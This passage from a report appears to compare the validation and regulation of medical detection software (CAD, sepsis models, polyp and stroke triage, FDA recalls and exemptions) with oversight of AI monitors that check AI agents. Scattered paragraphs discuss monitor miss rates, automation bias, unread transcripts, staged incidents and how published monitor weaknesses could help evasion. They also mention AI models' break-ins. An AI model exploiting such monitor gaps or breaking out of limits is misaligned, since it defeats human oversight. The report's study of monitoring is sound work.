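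Another fair objection is that the studies tested old technology. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, complained in 2011 that Fenton's latest data ended in 2006 and that CAD had improved greatly since. Fenton's 2011 study also used film mammograms, which clinics had to scan before the software could analyse them, and scanning may have made the software less accurate. Lehman's study used digital mammograms, but its data end in 2009. The results are good evidence that the software of that period brought no large benefit in American practice, but they don't show how well later programs work.

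### A sepsis model that spread without clearance

Hospitals also adopted some prediction software that the FDA had never cleared. Epic, which supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals, offered a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

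Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63.

At the threshold the researchers studied, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these patients had sepsis, so 12% of the alerts were correct. The model missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases. Clinicians were already treating many of the 843 patients, and an alert was most likely to help the 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly.

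Epic responded that hospitals need to tune the model before use. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC, though retraining the model could have. In 2022 Epic introduced a revised version and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. The 2021 results are for the earlier version and come from one hospital system.

The sepsis model's weakness showed up in a standalone test on existing patient records, without any study of how clinicians responded to alerts. A company that buys an AI monitor could likewise test it on a labelled sample of its own transcripts before relying on the seller's figures.

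## Randomized trials of newer detection software

Researchers have now run randomized trials of detection software in breast screening, colonoscopy and emergency stroke care. None of the large studies of mammography software in general use was randomized. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the software, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The results still depend on which outcome the researchers measured and what they compared the software with.

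### Replacing the second reader

The English trial CADET II tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a 1:1:28 ratio. Nearly all the women therefore had their film mammograms read both ways, and the main comparison was between the two methods on the same mammograms.

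Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). Each method found some cancers the other missed. One reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers, or about five more per 1,000.

CADET II's result looks better for CAD than those of the American studies, which found no clear benefit, but those studies did not compare CAD with a second reader. CADET II had no group with a single reader and no software, so it could not measure how much CAD helped a single reader. An English clinic could use the trial to estimate what it might lose by replacing its second reader with CAD, but an American clinic with one reader per mammogram would have to infer CAD's benefit from other studies of double reading.

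### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested newer software in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The table also uses group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

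| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's last one). Some are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grew too quickly for screening to catch. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. At these rates, a trial would need almost 590,000 women in each group to have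 an 80% chance of detecting a 12% reduction.

The interval cancers in the AI group also seemed less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 compared with 89), and fewer were stage T2 or above, which usually means larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues reported these differences only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, with no increase in false alarms. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. It can rise because screening finds more cancers or because fewer interval cancers appear afterwards. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction was only 0.6 per 1,000.

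Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Earlier treatment may still have helped some of these women, while others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. The trial's results so far cannot distinguish the two groups. They do show higher sensitivity for invasive cancers, whereas the older CAD programs mainly increased detection of DCIS.

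*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis of the full trial confirmed the increase in detection and found that AI support reduced the number of screen readings by 44.2%.

### A test of a way of working

The software in MASAI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The software also supported the radiologists as they read (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). If standard screening takes two readings per woman, a 44.2% reduction in readings means that about 88% of examinations had only one reader.

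MASAI therefore tested a whole workflow, and its results don't separate the benefit of sorting the examinations from the benefit of support during reading. A clinic that used the same program differently might get different results.

Every examination in MASAI also had at least one human reader, so the trial is not evidence for leaving low-scoring examinations unread. In a Norwegian study of the software version used in MASAI, 13% of cancers found at screening and 55% of interval cancers had scores below 10. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would still have read those mammograms, whereas nobody reads most of the transcripts that an AI monitor leaves unflagged.

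Other researchers have tested different arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two prospective studies that did not randomly assign women to separate groups:

| Study | Arrangement with AI | Compared with | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two radiologists, depending on the AI score | Two radiologists | 29% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist and AI | Two radiologists | 4% more |
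| ScreenTrustCAD | AI alone | Two radiologists | 2% fewer (not inferior) |
| AI-STREAM | One radiologist with AI | One radiologist without AI | 14% more |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also gives a combined estimate of 13% more cancers detected but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. AI-STREAM, from South Korea, is the closest to American practice, and its result suggests that newer software can help a single reader. A company should likewise test an AI monitor with the review arrangements it plans to use, because a result for two reviewers may not hold for one.

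### Finding polyps and preventing cancer

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, small growths that can develop into cancer. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. Most trials measure the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp.

The software usually raises this rate. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of eight detection programs. The ADR was higher with every program, by 2% to 36% in relative terms, but the increase was not statistically significant for two of them. None of the studies had data on later bowel cancers or deaths.

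Patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so researchers use the ADR as an intermediate outcome. But that link comes from comparing doctors, and a doctor with a high ADR may search more carefully and so find more of every kind of growth, including the dangerous ones. Software could raise the ADR mainly by marking tiny adenomas, most of which never become cancer, in which case the benefit would be much smaller.

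Some evidence supports this concern. MIMS's *AI fails to improve colonoscopic detection of advanced neoplasias* describes a randomized trial of 3,213 people whose stool tests showed signs of blood. Doctors found advanced growths, the kind most likely to become cancer, in 34.8% of people when they used the software and 34.6% when they did not. The software may also do less for some high-risk patients. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports on a trial in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer.

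HMP Global Learning Network describes one study that did find fewer cancers. It used American health records to compare colonoscopies from 2015 to 2019 with those from 2022 to 2025, when clinics were adopting AI, and found more adenomas and fewer interval cancers in the later period. However, much else in bowel screening may have changed between the two periods. The adenoma detection rate was also only 3.6% even in the AI period, whereas rates above 20% are normal, so the records probably missed most adenomas.

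Guideline panels have reached different positions on largely the same evidence. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) makes a weak recommendation against routine use of the software. It draws on 44 randomized trials with more than 30,000 participants and on a computer model that simulated 100,000 people over ten years. The model predicted little or no effect on bowel cancer or deaths from it, but the software might lead to more follow-up colonoscopies. These predictions depend on the model's assumptions, and ten years may be too short to show the benefit of removing slow-growing adenomas.

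The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against the software. The association accepts that the software improves the adenoma detection rate but has very little certainty about long-term outcomes. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* is more favourable and advises clinics to evaluate the software for use if available and cost-effective.

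Guidance from NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, allows hospitals to use six programs for four years while the manufacturers collect more evidence, including rates of cancer after colonoscopy (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, 2026). NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* names randomized trials as the preferred evidence on effectiveness and states that NICE will withdraw the guidance if manufacturers do not meet the conditions.

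*Efficacy of CAD in Screening Colonoscopy*, a French trial by University Hospital, Bordeaux that began in March 2026, will measure advanced adenomas three years after screening. This is still an intermediate outcome, but it is closer to cancer than the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

For an AI monitor, the number of correct flags is an intermediate outcome, and the harm from agents' actions is the final one. A monitor could double the number of correct flags in a trial without reducing harm, if the extra flags concern trivial violations or arrive too late for anyone to act.

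### Detection without the software

Trials usually compare doctors who use the software with the same or similar doctors working without it. If using the software makes doctors worse at unaided detection, the comparison group will do worse than doctors who have never used it, and the software will look more helpful than it is.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish centres. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study covered 19 experienced doctors during roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction.

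| Colonoscopies | Number | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors found adenomas in a larger share of patients before they had the software than in either of the last two rows. Comparing only those two rows would make it look as if the software simply raised the ADR by 2.9 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline in unaided detection may explain part of the benefit reported in earlier randomized trials.

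The six-point fall in unaided detection was statistically significant, both before and after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But this was an observational comparison of two periods, and the centres' workload was higher in the second. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and nearly doubled their number of colonoscopies. Busier doctors may have examined each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

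The apparent loss of skill also appeared in an intermediate outcome. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

A larger Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

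| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its original rate. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study cannot rule out a moderate loss. The study was also not randomized, and the less experienced doctors had many months to improve through ordinary practice.

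Both studies may be right. When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less attentive while they have regular access to the software and recover once that access ends.

Engineers who use a monitor to check AI agents could be affected in the same way. To find out, a company would have to measure how well the engineers catch problems before it introduces the monitor, then again on days when the monitor is off. Without the first measurement, the company could mistake a decline in the engineers' unaided work for a benefit of the monitor.

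### Minutes saved in stroke care

Some strokes occur when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot in a procedure called thrombectomy, which works better the sooner it starts. Triage software looks for such blockages on a CT scan and alerts the stroke team, so its trials can measure time as well as accuracy.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested Viz.ai's software at four hospitals in the Houston area. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the software and switches to it at a different time, because they thought it impractical to switch the alerts on for some patients and off for others. They chose the order at random, except that the main teaching hospital went last because it needed more time to prepare. The staggered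 switches helped them separate the software's effect from a general improvement in stroke care.

The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. With the software, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes, from a typical 100 minutes. The share of patients able to live independently after 90 days was 42% with the software and 32% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment, the confidence interval ran from 58% lower odds of independence with the software to four times the odds. The trial was therefore far too small to show whether patients recovered better.

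The death rate fell from 31% to 13%, a larger drop than an 11-minute gain would probably explain. The researchers could not explain the drop, although patients in the later group had slightly fewer carotid artery blockages, which carry a higher risk of death.

The hospitals introduced the alerts with a phone app that let the whole team view scans and exchange messages. The time saved may have come as much from better communication, or from staff working faster because colleagues could see their progress, as from the detection software. The trial also left out patients who never had a thrombectomy, so it could not measure how many people went untreated because the software missed a blockage.

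A faster alert does not always lead to faster treatment. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* compared patients before and after a hospital introduced a different program. The average time to a radiology report fell from 31 to 22 minutes, but the time from arrival to treatment did not change.

A stepped-wedge design would suit a company that is introducing an AI monitor to its engineering teams one at a time. If the company chose the order at random, it could compare teams that had the monitor with teams still waiting for it. There would probably be too few serious incidents to compare, so the company would have to stage some and measure how many each team stopped, and how quickly. Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous commands but did not compare working teams with and without a monitor.

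## Error reports, recalls and changes after clearance

Researchers look for a device's errors in trials and registry studies, but regulators get much of their routine information from people who happen to notice an error. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. FDA collects the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

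Clinicians and patients may report problems but have no legal duty to do so. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of reports, according to *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026). When detection software fails to mark a cancer, the error will therefore usually enter the database only if someone discovers the cancer, connects it with the software and tells the manufacturer.

### Ten years without a report

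When FDA proposed in 2018 to move more detection software to class II, it wrote in the Federal Register that it had received one report about these programs, more than ten years earlier. There had also been three recalls, only one of them in the previous ten years, and that one concerned a program that a company had distributed without approval. Detection software already in class II had no recalls and no reports in the same ten years. FDA concluded that the two groups were similarly safe and needed similar controls.

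FDA cited the same record in 2020 when it declined to require data from clinical use, although it kept its power to order a study of a class II device under certain conditions. By then, the large registry studies had found no clear benefit from mammography software.

In the largest of those studies, radiologists using the software found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with a sensitivity of 85.3%, so they missed about 0.7 per 1,000. At roughly 25.8 million examinations a year with the software, that would be about 18,000 missed cancers a year. The software would be responsible for only some of these, because some cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram and the software may have correctly marked others. Even so, the lack of any reports in ten years is weak evidence that the software was accurate, though it is better evidence that the programs rarely broke down in a way that users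 could see.

### Why a missed case seldom leads to a report

The radiologist often never learns that the software missed a cancer. If the radiologist doesn't see it either, the woman gets a normal result. Another hospital may find the cancer months later, but someone would then have to retrieve the old mammogram and the software's output to discover what went wrong.

A program with 75% sensitivity should miss one cancer in four, so a single miss does not show that it has malfunctioned. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That result is unremarkable, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the program gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated.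 Reports about individual patients will not reveal this fault, because it appears only across the group.

People may also blame a missed cancer on the radiologist, who is supposed to review the whole image whatever the software marks. It is unclear how often this prevents a report, but the database contains a related case from 2019. A patient received a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company found that the result was a false negative and attributed it to an analyst's mistake, not to the software. It did file a report, and FDA's rules cover injuries in which user error played a part. But a hospital that blames one of its own staff may be less likely to think of the case as a device problem.

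Software that is merely unhelpful is even less likely to be reported. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage program that doctors find useless and learn to ignore. Nobody would report it, because it hasn't broken or obviously hurt anyone.

Error reports about AI monitors would have similar gaps. Staff cannot report a miss in a transcript that nobody reads, and a company that publishes a miss rate can treat any single miss as expected. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents will mostly capture incidents that someone has already noticed. An operator can instead search for missed cases, as Anthropic did after its models' break-ins.

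### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319 reports and a home blood glucose monitor had 275. Only one of the six FDA product codes that now cover radiology CAD software for detection, diagnosis and triage appears in the count. That code covers triage software and had two reports. The count leaves out the older mammography programs, which went through premarket approval instead of 510(k) clearance.

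None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for devices in general. The two reports classified as deaths both involved the glucose monitor, and their descriptions indicated that the device was not the cause.

The database also doesn't record how often people use each device. Ten reports about a program used a million times may be less worrying than one report about a program used a thousand times. A long list of reports may even mean that a manufacturer is unusually diligent. Babic and colleagues warn against judging the two leading products by their report totals.

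### A warning about stroke software

On 11 April 2022 FDA wrote to health care providers about triage software for blocked arteries in the brain, the type of program that the Houston trial had tested. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), warned that providers might not know what the software was for, and that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. FDA based the warning on "information from real-world use" and did not cite any particular case of harm.

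The software only sorts the queue and cannot rule out a blockage, so a specialist must still read every scan it does not flag. Some programs also check only certain arteries and will not flag a blockage elsewhere. A doctor who takes the lack of an alert as a normal result could therefore miss a stroke even when the software performs exactly as tested.

Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient under tight time limits. This is plausible, and it would limit what a reminder can achieve, because the letter did nothing about the time pressure. FDA also acknowledged that performance in practice may not match the data manufacturers submit before sale. It said it was working with manufacturers to make sure providers understood the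 software's purpose and design.

People can make the same mistake with an AI monitor. If it checks an agent's commands but not its file edits, for example, engineers need to know that the absence of an alert is not evidence that the edits are safe.

### Recalls and missing validation

In a recall, the manufacturer may correct a device or remove it from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total if a recall is counted once for each device it affected. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

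A later study found a much less certain link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled.

| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
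| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Manufacturers recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. Most of the difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, such as whether the device included hardware. They estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, but the intervals overlapped widely. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The researchers counted this as higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

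The two studies drew on largely the same FDA list, so they are not independent tests. Both also measure only faults that someone found. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that these companies' products have more users, who find more faults.

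Few of the recalls seem to concern missed disease. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives one example recall for each of 40 devices. Most involve faults such as a weak battery, a flipped image or lost data. Only three clearly concern missed findings, and two of those had physical causes (weak chemical reagents and an electrical reset). A low recall rate for detection software may therefore mean that the software is accurate, or that its misses are hard to see.

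Problems with how people used a device were more closely associated with recalls. Ren and colleagues found reports of such problems for 31 devices, and manufacturers recalled 12 of those devices. Price cites a study in which problems of human use or workflow made up a minority of reports but were four times as likely as technical faults to harm patients.

### A proposal to monitor instead of review

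In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, asked FDA to exempt some CAD products from 510(k) review. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2025), a company that already had a clearance for detection, diagnosis or combined software could sell new products of any of these three types without another review. A company could do the same for new triage software only if it already had a clearance for triage software. The existing special controls would still apply, and the manufacturer would have to monitor the product after sale, provide more information about it and ensure that users had training.

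Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* argues that American radiologists must wait for tools that their colleagues in Britain, Australia and Hong Kong already use, while the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It says a program that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings could catch diseases that a busy hospital would otherwise overlook. The company also says that manufacturers drop findings from their American products in response to FDA's demands, and that FDA does not track this.

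These are real drawbacks if the software works. But Harrison.ai would profit from the change, and the number of tools on sale abroad does not show that patients there do better.

FDA can exempt a class II device from review if review is unnecessary to ensure that the device is safe and effective. One factor it considers is whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. The petition argued that radiologists would, because they look at the same images as the software.

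Several groups disagreed, including the Radiological Society of North America, which warned that failures of radiology AI "may be silent", appearing as missed findings or delayed diagnoses (RSNA 2026). It also argued that success with one product proves little about the next, since software for mammograms and software for lung scans involve different patients, images and diseases. Because systems for monitoring AI after sale were still underdeveloped, it said, the exemption would remove the main independent check before a better one existed.

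The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, similarly objected in its *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation* (2026) that nobody can know whether a device has a history of problems when much reporting is voluntary and good studies of devices already on sale are scarce. It warned that routine testing might eventually reveal a fault, but only after too many patients had been harmed. It cited mammography software as a product that spread widely before anyone had shown that it helped patients.

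ACR (2026), the American College of Radiology's comment on the petition, reported members' fears that hospitals would have to check the software themselves without being paid for the work, which small practices could not afford. The college did not ask FDA to reject the petition outright. If FDA granted the exemption, the college wanted manufacturers to supply data to an independent national registry and publish summaries of their products. It also wanted hospitals to be required to join the registry before using an exempted product.

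### Why FDA refused

FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, most of them opposed to it. Its letter gives three main arguments, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

FDA did not accept a past clearance as proof that a maker could properly develop a different device. A clearance shows only that one device met the standard. A new product may need different data, a different reference standard and people who understand a different clinical workflow. Even for the same disease, detection software and diagnosis software need different tests.

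FDA's own reviews supported this point. Over several years, it put every submission under one CAD product code on hold, which pauses the review while the company answers questions but does not reject the submission. The reasons included weak performance tests or poor results. Many of the companies already had an authorized CAD product.

Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if every company fails to satisfy FDA at the first attempt, the requirements need another look. Both explanations could be partly true. Judging between them would require knowing how often a hold led a company to improve its software or discover a real weakness, and how often it led only to more paperwork. Until that is known, the figure is a good reason not to assume that experienced companies will test their products adequately without review.

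FDA also said that users cannot readily see errors. A radiologist often cannot tell whether a mark on a mammogram is right without a biopsy, and the true answer may emerge only after a misdiagnosis has done harm. Because users cannot report errors they cannot see, this argument weakens FDA's 2020 reasoning that a lack of error reports was a sign the software was safe.

The petition would have let each manufacturer decide what monitoring its product needed, and FDA would have had no way to evaluate the plan. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, the agency cited the limits of monitoring after sale as one reason for keeping review before sale.

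Harrison.ai has since supported a narrower change, in which tests of the software alone would replace reader studies as the main evidence. It argues that clinicians routinely check the software's output. The American College of Radiology had also suggested that reader studies might matter less if only qualified specialists used the products. Experiments with mammography software count against this. In one, qualified radiologists ignored many correct marks, and in another they missed more of the cancers that the software had left unmarked.

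### Changes planned in advance

FDA suggested that Harrison.ai could achieve some of its aims with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to cleared software files a new 510(k) submission. With a PCCP, it describes future changes in its original submission and FDA reviews them in advance. Price explains that the plan must cover:

- what the manufacturer intends to change
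- how it will make each change
- how it will evaluate the effect.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. It cannot use the plan to give the software a new intended use, or to change the software so much that it is no longer equivalent to the device its clearance was based on.

Price gives an example from FDA's guidance of a program that helps clinicians assess skin lesions from smartphone photographs. Its plan could allow the manufacturer to extend the program to new phone cameras that meet stated specifications, after tests confirm that it still works with them. The manufacturer would need a new submission to sell a version for patients to use themselves, because the original plan covered only clinicians.

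A plan also needs a fixed point of comparison, such as the original version. Under the ordinary 510(k) route, a manufacturer can show that version B is equivalent to version A and that version C is equivalent to version B, although C may differ substantially from A. If a test is too small to detect a fall of two percentage points in sensitivity, five updates could each lose two points and still pass, for a total loss of ten. Comparing every version with the original as well as the previous one would make such a decline easier to catch.

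RSNA wants FDA to make these plans mandatory and to let radiologists, as well as manufacturers, report when software deviates from its expected performance. Hospitals often run several programs from different companies, and no single manufacturer can see how they affect one another. RSNA also asks for a full version history and access to old versions, so that hospitals can find out whether an update caused a problem. Harrison.ai objects that PCCPs do not reduce the evidence needed to initially bring a program that detects many findings to market.

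A PCCP also cannot prevent performance from changing when the software stays the same. Price notes that sepsis-prediction programs became much less accurate in 2020 because the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital. FDA has not yet authorized any medical AI that adjusts itself automatically to such changes.

An AI company could write a similar plan for a monitor. The plan might allow changes to the wording of the monitor's instructions if the revised version passes a predefined test on unseen cases, but require full validation before the monitor starts blocking actions without human review. It should also require a new test whenever the company replaces the agent being monitored, even if the monitor is unchanged.

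### Sharing failures and successes

Price argues that better error reports would still provide too little information. In autumn 2025, FDA asked for public comments on how to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect a gradual decline. Price wants any resulting system to collect good results as well as bad ones. If a program works unusually well for one group of patients, or a hospital finds a better way to fit it into staff routines, other hospitals should be able to learn from that.

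Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have changed substantially. Manufacturers would also check whether the software gives similar patients similar results. These reports would reveal some problems that produce no identifiable injury, although a manufacturer could still miss changes in the patients.

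Funding is a large obstacle to monitoring software, because insurers rarely pay hospitals to do it. Price suggests using the same infrastructure to collect safety data and lessons about what works, and using research grants to pay for reports that hospitals cannot produce automatically. Medicare could also combine funding with a requirement to report. Price doubts that this requirement would discourage innovation, since hospitals mainly want the software to work and finding a better way to use it costs less than developing a new product. One estimate put the cost of validating a kidney program and fitting it into a hospital's routine at $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 to build it from scratch.

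AI companies have another reason to keep quiet about their monitors' failures. A detailed description of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Companies could share these details confidentially with one another and with outside evaluators, and publish the miss rates without the attack methods.

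## What present rules ask of software that checks other software

The FDA reviews detection software before it goes on sale, and in 2026 it refused to exempt experienced manufacturers from that review. AI monitors and graders face no comparable review unless they are part of a product that is already regulated. Several laws and agreements mention monitoring, accuracy or human oversight, but none sets a minimum accuracy for a monitor.

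| Rule | Covers an AI monitor or grader? | Requires measured accuracy? | Requires a test with people? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Only in a high-risk use | Yes, but no minimum | No | Usually the provider, then national authorities |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Yes, if a leading model's safety depends on it | Evidence that it works, but no set measure | No | The EU's AI Office |
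| EU Digital Services Act | Only software that moderates users' content | Yes, with published error rates | No | Regulators, plus auditors for the largest platforms |
| State laws on frontier AI | Indirectly, through the developer's safety framework | No minimum | No | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| California SB 243 | Only detection of suicidal users by companion chatbots | No | No | Users can sue |
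| White House Accord | Yes | No | No | The company's own team and an outside auditor |
| Aviation tool qualification | Only tools used to develop or check aircraft software | Tests against written requirements | No | Aviation authorities |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main accuracy and oversight requirements on high-risk systems, which it identifies largely by their use. Its list includes software that grades students or evaluates employees, but not software that grades a chatbot's answers or monitors a coding agent. A monitor could still come under these rules as a safety component, for example in the operation of an electricity grid.

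Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no numerical level for any use. If the monitor is only one component of the system, the provider could report the whole system's accuracy without disclosing what the monitor misses.

Article 14 covers human oversight, which is meant to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour and "remain aware" of automation bias.

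If a provider tries to meet the last requirement with a warning in the manual, people may still miss the system's errors. The radiologists in Taplin's experiment presumably knew that the software could miss cancers, yet they still found fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked. A reader study would show whether people catch the system's errors, which a check of the manual can't do.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's requirement to enable awareness of automation bias would be hard to enforce, and that the Act does too little about design and context as causes of that bias. The requirement applies to the provider, but the company using the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets and how long they have. A provider could therefore comply fully with the Act and still have customers whose reviewers approve nearly everything.

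None of these requirements applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Once the rules apply, providers of most stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance, and national authorities can investigate afterwards.

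### Technical standards and the missing pass mark

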